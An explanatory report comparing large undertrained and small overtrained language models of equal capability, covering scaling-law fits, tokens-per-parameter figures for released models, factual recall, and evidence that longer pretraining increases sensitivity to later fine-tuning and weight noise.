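# Safety Differences Between Large Undertrained and Small Overtrained Language Models of Equal Capability

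## Why small models are trained on so much text

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose how large to make it and how much text to train it on. A large model trained on comparatively little text may score the same on standard tests as a small model trained on an enormous amount, but the two may still differ in safety. One might degrade more when compressed, or lose its safe behaviour more easily under further training. It might also retain more of its training data, or be harder for researchers to understand.

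Makers of small models have mostly taken the second route, and the amounts of text keep growing.

### The terms of training

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Small models today have between a few hundred million and a few billion of them. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the model predicts each next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. The pretraining loss measures how poor those predictions are, normally on text outside the training set, so a lower loss means a better model. After each batch, an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that adjustment, and developers usually lower it towards the end of the run.

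Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave well. The resulting refusals and habits are the model's safeguards. They depend on the same weights as everything else the model learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change the safeguards too.

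### From 20 tokens per parameter to 80,000

Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, according to the usual rule given by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. On a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size therefore means halving the amount of training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the split with the lowest loss, known as the compute-optimal ratio, was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The exact number varies with the data and the training set-up, but 20 remains the usual reference point.

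Training on about 20 tokens per parameter is the right choice for a developer who cares only about the cost of training. But a developer pays for training once and pays for running the model on every query. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 7 × 10^23 operations. The same number of operations could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, and by the 2022 result the larger model should have had the lower loss. It would also have needed nearly ten times as much computation to run, since producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. Once users have generated about five trillion tokens with the small model, the operations saved by not running the larger one equal those used in training.

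On a phone or laptop, where the user supplies the hardware, memory and speed limit the size of the model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) from Liquid AI, a company that builds models for such devices, describes an automated search over model designs that rejected every candidate that needed too much memory or ran too slowly. A later model with 2.6 billion parameters fits in under 2.5 gigabytes and produces about 30 tokens a second on a phone, according to Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026). Once the device has fixed the model's size, training on more text is one of the few remaining ways to improve it.

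More text keeps helping, at least before anyone modifies the model. Springer and colleagues tested successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of OLMo-1B, a fully open model, up to 3 trillion training tokens, about 150 times the compute-optimal amount. The base model was still improving on every task they tried.

Published token counts show how much text developers use per parameter. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) lists counts for several open models, and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 1.2B Base* and *LFM2.5-230M* (2026) provide the extreme cases. The ratios below are tokens divided by parameters, rounded.

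| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Token count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 190 | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 260 | Springer and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | Springer and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
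| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 34 trillion | 13,000 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | 83,000 | Liquid AI |

These ratios are less precise than they look, because it is not always clear which parameters to count. One LFM2 model has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion of them for any given token, a design called mixture of experts. It was trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, so its ratio is about 1,300 counting all parameters and above 6,500 counting only those used per token. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, one of the main small models of 2026, has a similar ambiguity, with 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of about 5 billion. It is not in the table because Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no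 token count in its account of pretraining, which it describes as similar to Gemma 3's.

Liquid AI extended pretraining from 10 to 28 trillion tokens between two generations of its 1.2-billion-parameter model. In informal testing, reviewers at the newsletter Interconnects found that the new version performed very close to a Qwen3 model more than three times its size, and they credited the longer pretraining. But the company had also greatly expanded the reinforcement learning that followed, as it explains in *Introducing LFM2.5*, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

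*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports a contrary result. Its 950-million-parameter model equals or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on 11.7% as many tokens, or about 4,400 tokens per parameter against 60,000. Some of this is because the MobileLLM model is more than 1.5 times as large. But the choice of data and the later training evidently matter a lot too, so tokens per parameter is a poor guide to how good a model is.

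Olmicro, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), may be the most useful recent release for research on the effects of training length. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share one architecture and one training recipe, and Ai2 has published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints with them, according to a summary of the technical report, *Olmicro* (2026). Researchers can therefore vary size and training length separately, which few other collections of models allow.

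### Distillation, a third route

Some capable small models get much of their skill from a larger one through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Ordinary pretraining shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, and this extra information can help the student learn more from the same amount of text.

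*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI made a series of small models by cutting down a larger one. The developers reduced a 24-billion-parameter parent model to 14 billion by removing the layers that changed their input least and shrinking the rest, then trained the result to match the parent's outputs. They cut the 14-billion model to 8 billion, trained it with the same teacher, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The models were trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen3 family. The smallest still scores close to Qwen3 4B on a broad knowledge test (73.5 to 75.9) and well above it on mathematics (60.1 to 40.5).

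The child's own training comes to at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, a modest figure for a model of this size. But this count leaves out the text its parent was trained on, and the child starts from the parent's weights. *Small LLMs* (2026) illustrates how much a model can inherit this way by comparing two 4-billion-parameter models. One was trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens and averaged 55.5% over eight tests. The other was cut from a parent trained on 200 billion tokens, then retrained on 30 billion, and averaged 69.4%.

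Distillation and long training usually go together. Liquid AI pretrained its LFM2 models with a teacher model, using at least 10 trillion tokens. It used a 350-million-parameter teacher to fine-tune LFM2.5-230M. For LFM2.5-2.6B, it trained a specialist teacher for each of several subjects and distilled them into one student after pretraining. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google pretrained Gemma 3 by distillation, using 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version. Gemma 4 follows a similar method, so its small versions probably had a teacher too. A safety difference between one of these models and a larger one could come from the teacher as easily as from the length of training.

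### What overtraining is not

Here, "overtrained" means only that a model was pretrained far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, although the word misleadingly suggests that something went wrong.

Overfitting is a different thing. An overfitted model has adapted to its particular training texts at the expense of new ones, so its loss on unseen text rises. This happens mainly when a developer passes over the same data many times. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 16 passes over their data, to measure the damage. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds to the loss an amount

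P × R × (N / U)

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, and P a constant fitted to the results. The last factor is tokens per parameter turned upside down. For a given number of repeats, then, a small model with a great deal of distinct text overfits least, and with no repeats the penalty disappears. By this measure the typical overtrained model is about as far from overfitting as a model can be.

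Repeated data should be counted separately from new data. Lovelace and colleagues describe training on several passes as already widespread, and developers often use their best material more than once. A total of 28 trillion training tokens may therefore include repeated text. Two models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters may have been trained on their documents a different number of times, which matters a good deal for memorization.

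Over-long fine-tuning means training for too many steps on a small set of examples after pretraining has ended, and it can harm a model with any ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters. Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for a different effect, in which longer pretraining improves the base model but makes the fine-tuned model worse.

"Undertrained" is a relative term. This report uses it for models trained at or below the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of training compute. Few recent open models qualify, even large ones. OLMo 2 32B was trained at more than nine times that ratio, and SmolLM3 at more than 180 times. Comparisons between released models therefore tend to set a moderately overtrained model against a heavily overtrained one. To study a truly undertrained model, researchers usually have to train one themselves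 or take an early checkpoint from a longer run. The learning rate has usually not yet come down at an early checkpoint, which complicates the comparison.

### Why it matters for safety

A company that serves a large model from its own computers can keep the weights private, watch for misuse, and correct the model later. It loses most of that control if it publishes the weights, and small models are the easiest for people to download and alter. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, describes models under 3 billion parameters as the practical choice for running on users' devices. Developers also publish the weights of very large models, such as GLM 5.2 with 744 billion parameters, but far fewer people have the hardware to retrain one.

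Compressing models to run on small devices is close to routine. Google offers a version of Gemma 4 E2B that takes up 0.8 gigabytes instead of 4.6, and it prepared the model for this by simulating the compressed weights' lower precision during training. Third parties also compress models without the developer's involvement. In March 2026 Alibaba released four small Qwen3.5 models, which Artificial Analysis describes in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), and the company Mirai has since published a version of the 2-billion-parameter model with the weights cut to 4 bits each.

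Retraining by outsiders is just as common. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) continued pretraining Gemma 4 E2B on Assamese, a language of north-eastern India that Gemma's tokenizer handles badly, and then fine-tuned the model. Liquid AI invites users to "download, fine-tune, and deploy without restrictions", and its own engineers needed only a quick fine-tune to get the 230-million-parameter model to turn spoken-style commands into actions for a humanoid robot.

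None of these people intended to remove a safeguard. Google filtered Gemma 4's training data, trained the model to follow its safety policies and tested it, but those tests apply only to the weights Google released. Users often run a compressed or retrained version, and whether its safeguards still work depends on how robust the original weights are to these changes.

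## What it means for two models to be equally capable

Before comparing the safety of a large undertrained model with that of a small overtrained one, researchers must make sure that neither is more capable. They can match the two on pretraining loss, average score over a set of benchmarks (standard tests), or score on each benchmark. A pair that matches in one of these ways may not match in the others.

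Two models with equal average scores on a benchmark would almost certainly still differ by subject. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compares two DeepMind models trained with about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Despite its lower average, Gopher scored higher in four subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

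Loss and benchmarks can also rank models differently. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, of two model designs trained at the same learning rate, the one with slightly lower training loss did worse on benchmarks.

Matching two models on every benchmark is the strictest option, but *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single test varies a lot between checkpoints, particularly for small models. Averages over many tests vary less, as do graded measures, which use the probability a model gives to the right answer.

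Loss varies less from checkpoint to checkpoint, but its value depends on the text used to measure it. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) estimated the best model size for a fixed compute budget using different validation texts. The estimates varied by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are, so comparing models that split text into tokens differently requires a further correction, usually a conversion to bits per byte.

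### The loss formula and an example pair

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that a simple formula described their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, since the preceding words of a text never fully determine the next one. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is too small to represent every pattern in language, and B/D^b is the loss added because it was trained on too little text. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

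Because the loss adds a size term and a data term, a small model can compensate for its size by training on more text, but only up to a point, since the data term cannot fall below zero. However long a model of size N trains, its loss never falls below E + A/N^a.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a 2-billion-parameter model would need about 0.53 trillion tokens to reach the same loss as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens (20 tokens per parameter). E is the same for both models, so we only need to compare the size and data terms. For the 7B model, these are 0.183 and 0.311, which add up to 0.494. The 2B model's size term is 0.280, so its data term must be 0.214 for the losses to match.

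The answer changes a great deal with other constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit's published exponents were rounded too coarsely and that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, obtained a third set of constants using a different body of text and models of up to 600 million parameters.

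| Constants | A | a | B | b | 7B model's loss above E | Tokens the 2B model needs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.494 | 0.53 trillion | 270 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.460 | 0.67 trillion | 330 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.356 | 1.39 trillion | 690 |
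| Qin and colleagues | 205 | 0.283 | 16,597 | 0.435 | 0.571 | 1.20 trillion | 600 |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is a better guide than the original constants, which imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives roughly 20, in line with the ratio used for Chinchilla itself and the results of the two other methods in the same paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical advice sound despite the disputes over the original team's fit. Qin and colleagues' constants give a similar answer from separate data, which is mildly reassuring, though both fits have wide margins of error.

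The example pair is therefore a 7B model trained on 140 billion tokens and a 2B model trained on 1.4 trillion. The small model takes about 2.8 times as much computation to train and less than a third as much to run.

Under the refit, a 1B model could never catch up with the 7B model, because its size term alone (0.357) is just above the 7B model's total (0.356). That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the fit, so the exact cut-off is uncertain. Raising the exponent a by 0.001, a twentieth of its standard error, would let the 1B model catch up in principle, but only after more than 20 quadrillion tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, it would need just 2.4 trillion. Extra text probably stops being a practical substitute for size at around a seventh of the larger model's parameters.

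The runs behind the refit used at most 500 billion tokens, so the figure of 1.4 trillion is an extrapolation. Qin and colleagues do cite earlier work in which such formulas worked well far above 20 tokens per parameter. The formula also assumes that every token is new, as Lovelace and colleagues stress. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text is less useful than new text, and becomes even less useful as the number of tokens per parameter rises. A developer who had to repeat documents would therefore need more than 1.4 trillion tokens in total.

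### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

The loss is an average over every token in the validation text, and two models can reach the same average by making different mistakes. In the example pair, the 7B model's excess loss comes about equally from its size and from its limited training text, while nearly four fifths of the 2B model's excess loss comes from its size. The formula does not show which words each model gets wrong, or how changing its weights would affect it.

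There is fairly strong evidence that loss predicts ability in unmodified models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested their checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for all three sizes, so a small model late in training did as well as a large one early in training if their losses were equal. On the four hardest tests, models of every size scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

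Many of those checkpoints came from the middle of a run, before the learning rate had come down. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with a complete learning rate schedule. The result held, but these models did no better than guessing on the four hardest tests, so the finding for difficult questions depends on the mid-run checkpoints. The team also checked Meta's original LLaMA models and found one exception, the 65B model, which scored below smaller models of equal loss early in its training. Smoothing of the published curves might explain this.

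Later work supports this, provided that the training data are the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on benchmark answers. Changing the model size, the optimizer settings or even to a quite different architecture hardly affected the relation, but changing the training data shifted it substantially. Qin and colleagues report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmarks in models of up to 600 million parameters.

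In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found instead that larger models did better on new tasks than smaller models with nearly the same loss. They generated artificial text with known statistics, so that they could train models until the loss was almost as low as possible. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to measure how useful these were for a new task. The larger models did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of text.

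They linked this advantage to sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. A large network can reproduce anything a smaller one does, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller one's. On one kind of text, their measure of curvature fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, while accuracy on the new task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off also flattened the models and improved their accuracy, by 1.6 and 4.0 points on two of the datasets.

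In a matched pair, these two effects would oppose each other, because one model is larger and the other is trained for longer. It is also unclear whether either effect occurs in ordinary pretraining, which ends well before the loss reaches its minimum.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues gave questions to unmodified models, whereas Liu and colleagues tested how well something new could be built on top of the models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a similar gap in realistic models of the same family, size and training length that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. In three of five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning. Equal loss is therefore good evidence that two unmodified models have similar average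 ability, if they share their training data. It is much weaker evidence about how they will behave after modification, and most of the safety questions here concern modified models.

### Rare facts

A small model that matches a large one on loss may still store fewer rare facts. A model has to store each rare fact separately, such as the founding year of an obscure university, whereas one grammar rule applies to many sentences. Estimates put a model's storage capacity at only two to four bits per parameter.

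The best controlled evidence comes from Roberts and colleagues, who trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, varying the balance between size and text within each budget. For a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the model with the lowest overall loss, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more. This was partly because of the mix of training data. But when they varied the mix at the smallest budget, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code at the same share of relevant text.

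If two models use the same training compute and reach the same loss, but one is larger than the optimal size and the other smaller, the larger should be better at factual questions and the smaller at programming. Du and colleagues saw no such gap on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where models of different sizes scored alike at equal loss. They judged this from plots of accuracy, so they could have missed a modest difference, and Roberts and colleagues found that larger models' advantage on factual questions was greatest at small training budgets. The gap may therefore be small for facts that appear often in the training text.

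Several studies measured recall in released models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested six kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and official languages. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts a model had never stored from those it had stored but failed to retrieve. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used obscure questions with more than one documented answer and counted how often a model gave all of them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed.

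| Study | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory vs. Context?* | Facts recalled | Pythia 160M: 13% | Pythia 12B: 53% |
| *Memory vs. Context?* | Facts recalled | Qwen3 0.6B: 28% | Qwen3 14B: 64% |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | Facts never stored | Gemma 3 1B: 85% | Gemma 3 27B: 23% |
| Smith and colleagues | References fully verified | Llama 8B: 30% | Llama 405B: 72% |
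| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | All answers given | Average below 10B: 5.5% | Best above 1,000B: 52.4% |

None of these comparisons controls for capability. The larger models are better at nearly everything, so some of the difference in recall comes from their higher overall quality.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closer to the case of equal scores. Li tested 93 open models on about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones on these questions. They do much better on reasoning benchmarks, and Li describes a 7B model from 2026 as equal to a 70B model from 2023 on MMLU. By Li's trend line, those two models would still be about 16 points apart on the factual questions. Developers greatly increased training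 tokens per parameter over those years, so the lack of improvement suggests that longer training does little for knowledge of rare facts, although Li tested the effect of release date rather than token count.

On the same trend line, a 7B model would lead a 2B model by about 9 points. That estimate is probably too large for the example pair, because nearly all the models used to fit the line are overtrained and the example's 7B model is not. If both models were trained on the same kind of text, the 2B model's 1.4 trillion tokens would contain each rare fact about ten times as often as the 7B model's training data.

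Smith and colleagues' results give a rough comparison of these two advantages. In their fit, the quality of a model's references rises with 1.48 × log₁₀ N + 0.46 × log₁₀ S, where N is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic. Having 3.5 times the parameters adds 0.81, and a tenfold increase in S adds 0.46, which favours the larger model. But a topic with ten times as many publications also has more facts to learn, so the 0.46 probably understates the benefit of seeing the same fact ten times as often. The larger model probably holds more rare facts, but its lead could be small.

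### Why released models rarely form matched pairs

Under the formula, models of different sizes in one family cannot be equally capable if they share the same training text. They have the same D, and therefore the same data term, so the larger model has the lower loss. If the 7B model were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens like its 2B counterpart, its loss would be 0.26 above E, compared with 0.36 for the 2B model. The larger models in such a family also have fewer tokens per parameter, so any difference in safety might be due to their size, their lower ratio or their greater capability.

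Models from different families can have equal scores but tend to differ in many other ways, of which training data is probably the most important. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that just removing duplicate documents from a dataset slightly changed the relation between loss and test results. LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation, which Du and colleagues attribute to better data filtering as well as more text.

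Age is a particular problem for this comparison because the well-known models that were clearly undertrained, such as GPT-3 and Gopher, are old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them at 1.7 and about 1 token per parameter, respectively. Comparing one of them with a recent small model would mix the effect of training length with several years of progress in data, architecture and safety training.

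Distillation also makes models harder to compare. In *Memory vs. Context?*, a Ministral 3 base model recalled 78% of the facts, while Qwen3 14B recalled 64%. The Ministral models trained on far less text than Qwen3, but they may have got many of their facts from the larger model they were cut down from. Even without distillation, Smith and colleagues found that models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 on their quality scale from 0 to 1.

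Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, can also distort measurements of ability. Li's estimates, based only on factual answers, put Nvidia's heavily post-trained Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. Li suspects that Scout often declined to answer. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 as it refused more questions, though it may not have lost any knowledge. The problem is worse in a safety comparison because refusals are part of what is measured, so the two models should have identical safety training, or none.

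A sound matched pair therefore has to come from one developer and share the same data and training recipe. Each model also needs its own complete learning rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that final loss was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run, so an early checkpoint of a large model is an imperfect substitute for a large model whose schedule was set for a short run.

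Even if two models were exactly equal in capability, comparing them would not show whether size or training length caused a difference in safety, since they differ in both. It would help to add a third model with the same size as one and the same amount of training text as the other. In the example, this could be a 7B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

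## Longer pretraining and damage from later weight changes

Two models that perform equally well on release may perform differently after fine-tuning or compression. Springer and colleagues argue that the longer a model is pretrained, the more of its ability it loses when its weights later change. If they are right, the small overtrained model in a matched pair should lose more of its ability than the large undertrained one.

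An early abstract described the effect as "fundamental" and treated as false the usual assumption that better pretraining gives better final models. The version published at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, makes the more cautious claim that extended pretraining "can" make models harder to fine-tune.

### Sensitivity and catastrophic overtraining

A model's sensitivity is how much its loss rises when its weights change by a given amount. For random changes this is

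sensitivity = average of L(θ + ε) − L(θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights, L for the pretraining loss, and ε for random noise of a fixed strength. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, though in a direction that depends on the examples, and the same subtraction then gives the damage to the model's general ability. Springer and colleagues use the term "progressive sensitivity" for a rise in this quantity as pretraining continues.

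Catastrophic overtraining is a stronger condition, in which pretraining past a certain number of tokens (the "inflection point") makes the model worse after a given modification, even though the unmodified model is still improving.

Suppose, for example, that doubling the length of pretraining lowers a model's loss by 0.05, and that fine-tuning raises the loss by 0.10 after the shorter run. If fine-tuning raises the loss by 0.12 after the longer run, the model has become more sensitive, but the fine-tuned model is still better by 0.03. If fine-tuning raises it by 0.20, the fine-tuned model is worse by 0.05, which is catastrophic overtraining.

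Both models in a matched pair start from the same loss, so whichever is more sensitive to a given weight change ends up worse, even if neither has reached its inflection point. Sensitivity therefore matters more than the inflection point for this comparison.

### Evidence from released models

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each in the same way. One of their datasets was Anthropic-HH, which has about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used only the preferred answers. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model (here Llama-3-70B-Instruct) judges whether a model's answers are better than those of a reference model.

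After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall it did about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit. Fine-tuning on a second instruction dataset, Tulu, also gave worse results when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

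The team also trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images. Longer pretraining kept improving the scores on image questions, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. After this training, the most heavily pretrained checkpoints scored lower than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be protected, but the result could also mean that the decline depends on tokens per parameter. The 1B model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 7B model had reached only about 430 at 3 trillion tokens. It would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio.

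A more serious problem with the OLMo-1B result is that all six checkpoints come from one training run, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. It is unclear which way this biases the comparison. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1B model that completed its learning rate schedule at 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens in a longer run. The two had nearly equal scores before fine-tuning (49.4% and 49.1%). After fine-tuning, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved only 9.4%. This suggests that OLMo's earlier checkpoints were at a disadvantage, yet they still did better. But learning rate decay may itself make a model fragile, which would have put the later checkpoints at a disadvantage instead.

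### Controlled experiments

To separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The models had 15, 30 or 90 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. Each run had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero. The main results are for the 30M model, whose runs span about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

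They first added random noise to the finished weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the spread of that layer's weights before training, so that models with different amounts of pretraining received the same disturbance. They measured the damage in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. At any given noise strength, the damage rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

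The perplexity of the disturbed models followed a U-shaped curve as training length increased. Early in training, the model improves quickly and is not very sensitive to noise, so more pretraining lowers perplexity even after the noise is added. Later, improvement slows while sensitivity keeps growing, and perplexity rises. The rise begins after fewer tokens when the noise is stronger, and with weak noise it may begin only beyond the longest run.

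Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The team used ten datasets, including mathematics, code and film review classification. They used the learning rate as a proxy for the size of the weight change. To check this, they measured how far the weights had moved and found that the distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining. So larger weight changes do not explain why the longer-trained models were damaged more.

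In practice, developers choose a learning rate that suits the model. A sensitive model can be fine-tuned in smaller steps, and this may avoid the damage if it can still learn the new task that way. Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the best learning rate stays the same as pretraining gets longer, the model eventually gets worse at both the new task and general text.
- If the best rate falls slowly, performance on the new task may keep improving while general ability declines.
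- If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the greater sensitivity, and both keep improving.

The experiments produced all three outcomes. For each of six datasets, the team chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task, then checked whether very long pretraining had made the fine-tuned 30M model worse.

| Fine-tuning data | Worse at the new task | Worse on general web text |
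|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | No | Yes |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | No | Yes |
| SIQA (social situations) | No | No |
| MR (film reviews) | No | Yes |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (types of question) | Yes | No |

The rise in sensitivity is thus the more consistent finding, while catastrophic overtraining depends on the task and on how the developer fine-tunes. Developers can protect general ability by using a learning rate below the best one for the new task, but the model then learns that task less well.

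The objection about unequal learning rates does not apply to these experiments, because every model finished its schedule. The experiments do not show that learning rate decay is harmless, since every run used it. The models are also tiny, and none was undertrained. Even the 90M model with the shortest run was trained on 44 tokens per parameter, more than twice the compute-optimal ratio.

### Why learning more could make a network fragile

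Springer and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a much simpler network with two layers, which multiplies its input by one d × d weight matrix and then by another. Its task is to reproduce a fixed matrix, which can be broken down into d independent components, or features. The strengths of these features are the matrix's singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d.

If such a network starts with very small weights, it learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Its loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features it hasn't learned yet, so learning feature n lowers the loss by σ_n².

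If independent noise with variance γ² is added to every weight, whatever one matrix has learned amplifies the noise in the other, because the network multiplies the two matrices together. Each matrix stores a learned feature of strength σ_n as √σ_n, so for each such feature, the noise in each matrix adds dγ²σ_n to the expected loss, or 2dγ²σ_n in total. A feature not yet learned adds nothing, because its weights are close to zero.

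The net change in the noisy loss from learning feature n is the added damage minus the improvement. In the idealised case it is exactly

2dγ²σ_n − σ_n² = (2dγ² − σ_n)σ_n

The theorem gives this expression as a lower bound. Learning a feature therefore does harm if its strength is below 2dγ². The model learns strong features first, and they help despite the noise, while the weak ones it learns later may do more harm than good.

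For example, if d = 5, γ² = 0.05 and the features have strengths 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5. The noise in one matrix also multiplies the noise in the other, which adds a constant 0.31 regardless of how much the network has learned.

| Features learned | Strength of the newest | Loss without noise | Loss added by noise | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.20 | 0.31 | 2.51 | – |
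| 1 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 2.01 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.77 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.51 | 1.71 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.71 | 1.75 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 | +0.06 |

Without noise, the network improves at every step, but with noise it performs best after three features and starts to get worse with the fourth. This is the same U-shaped curve as in the experiments.

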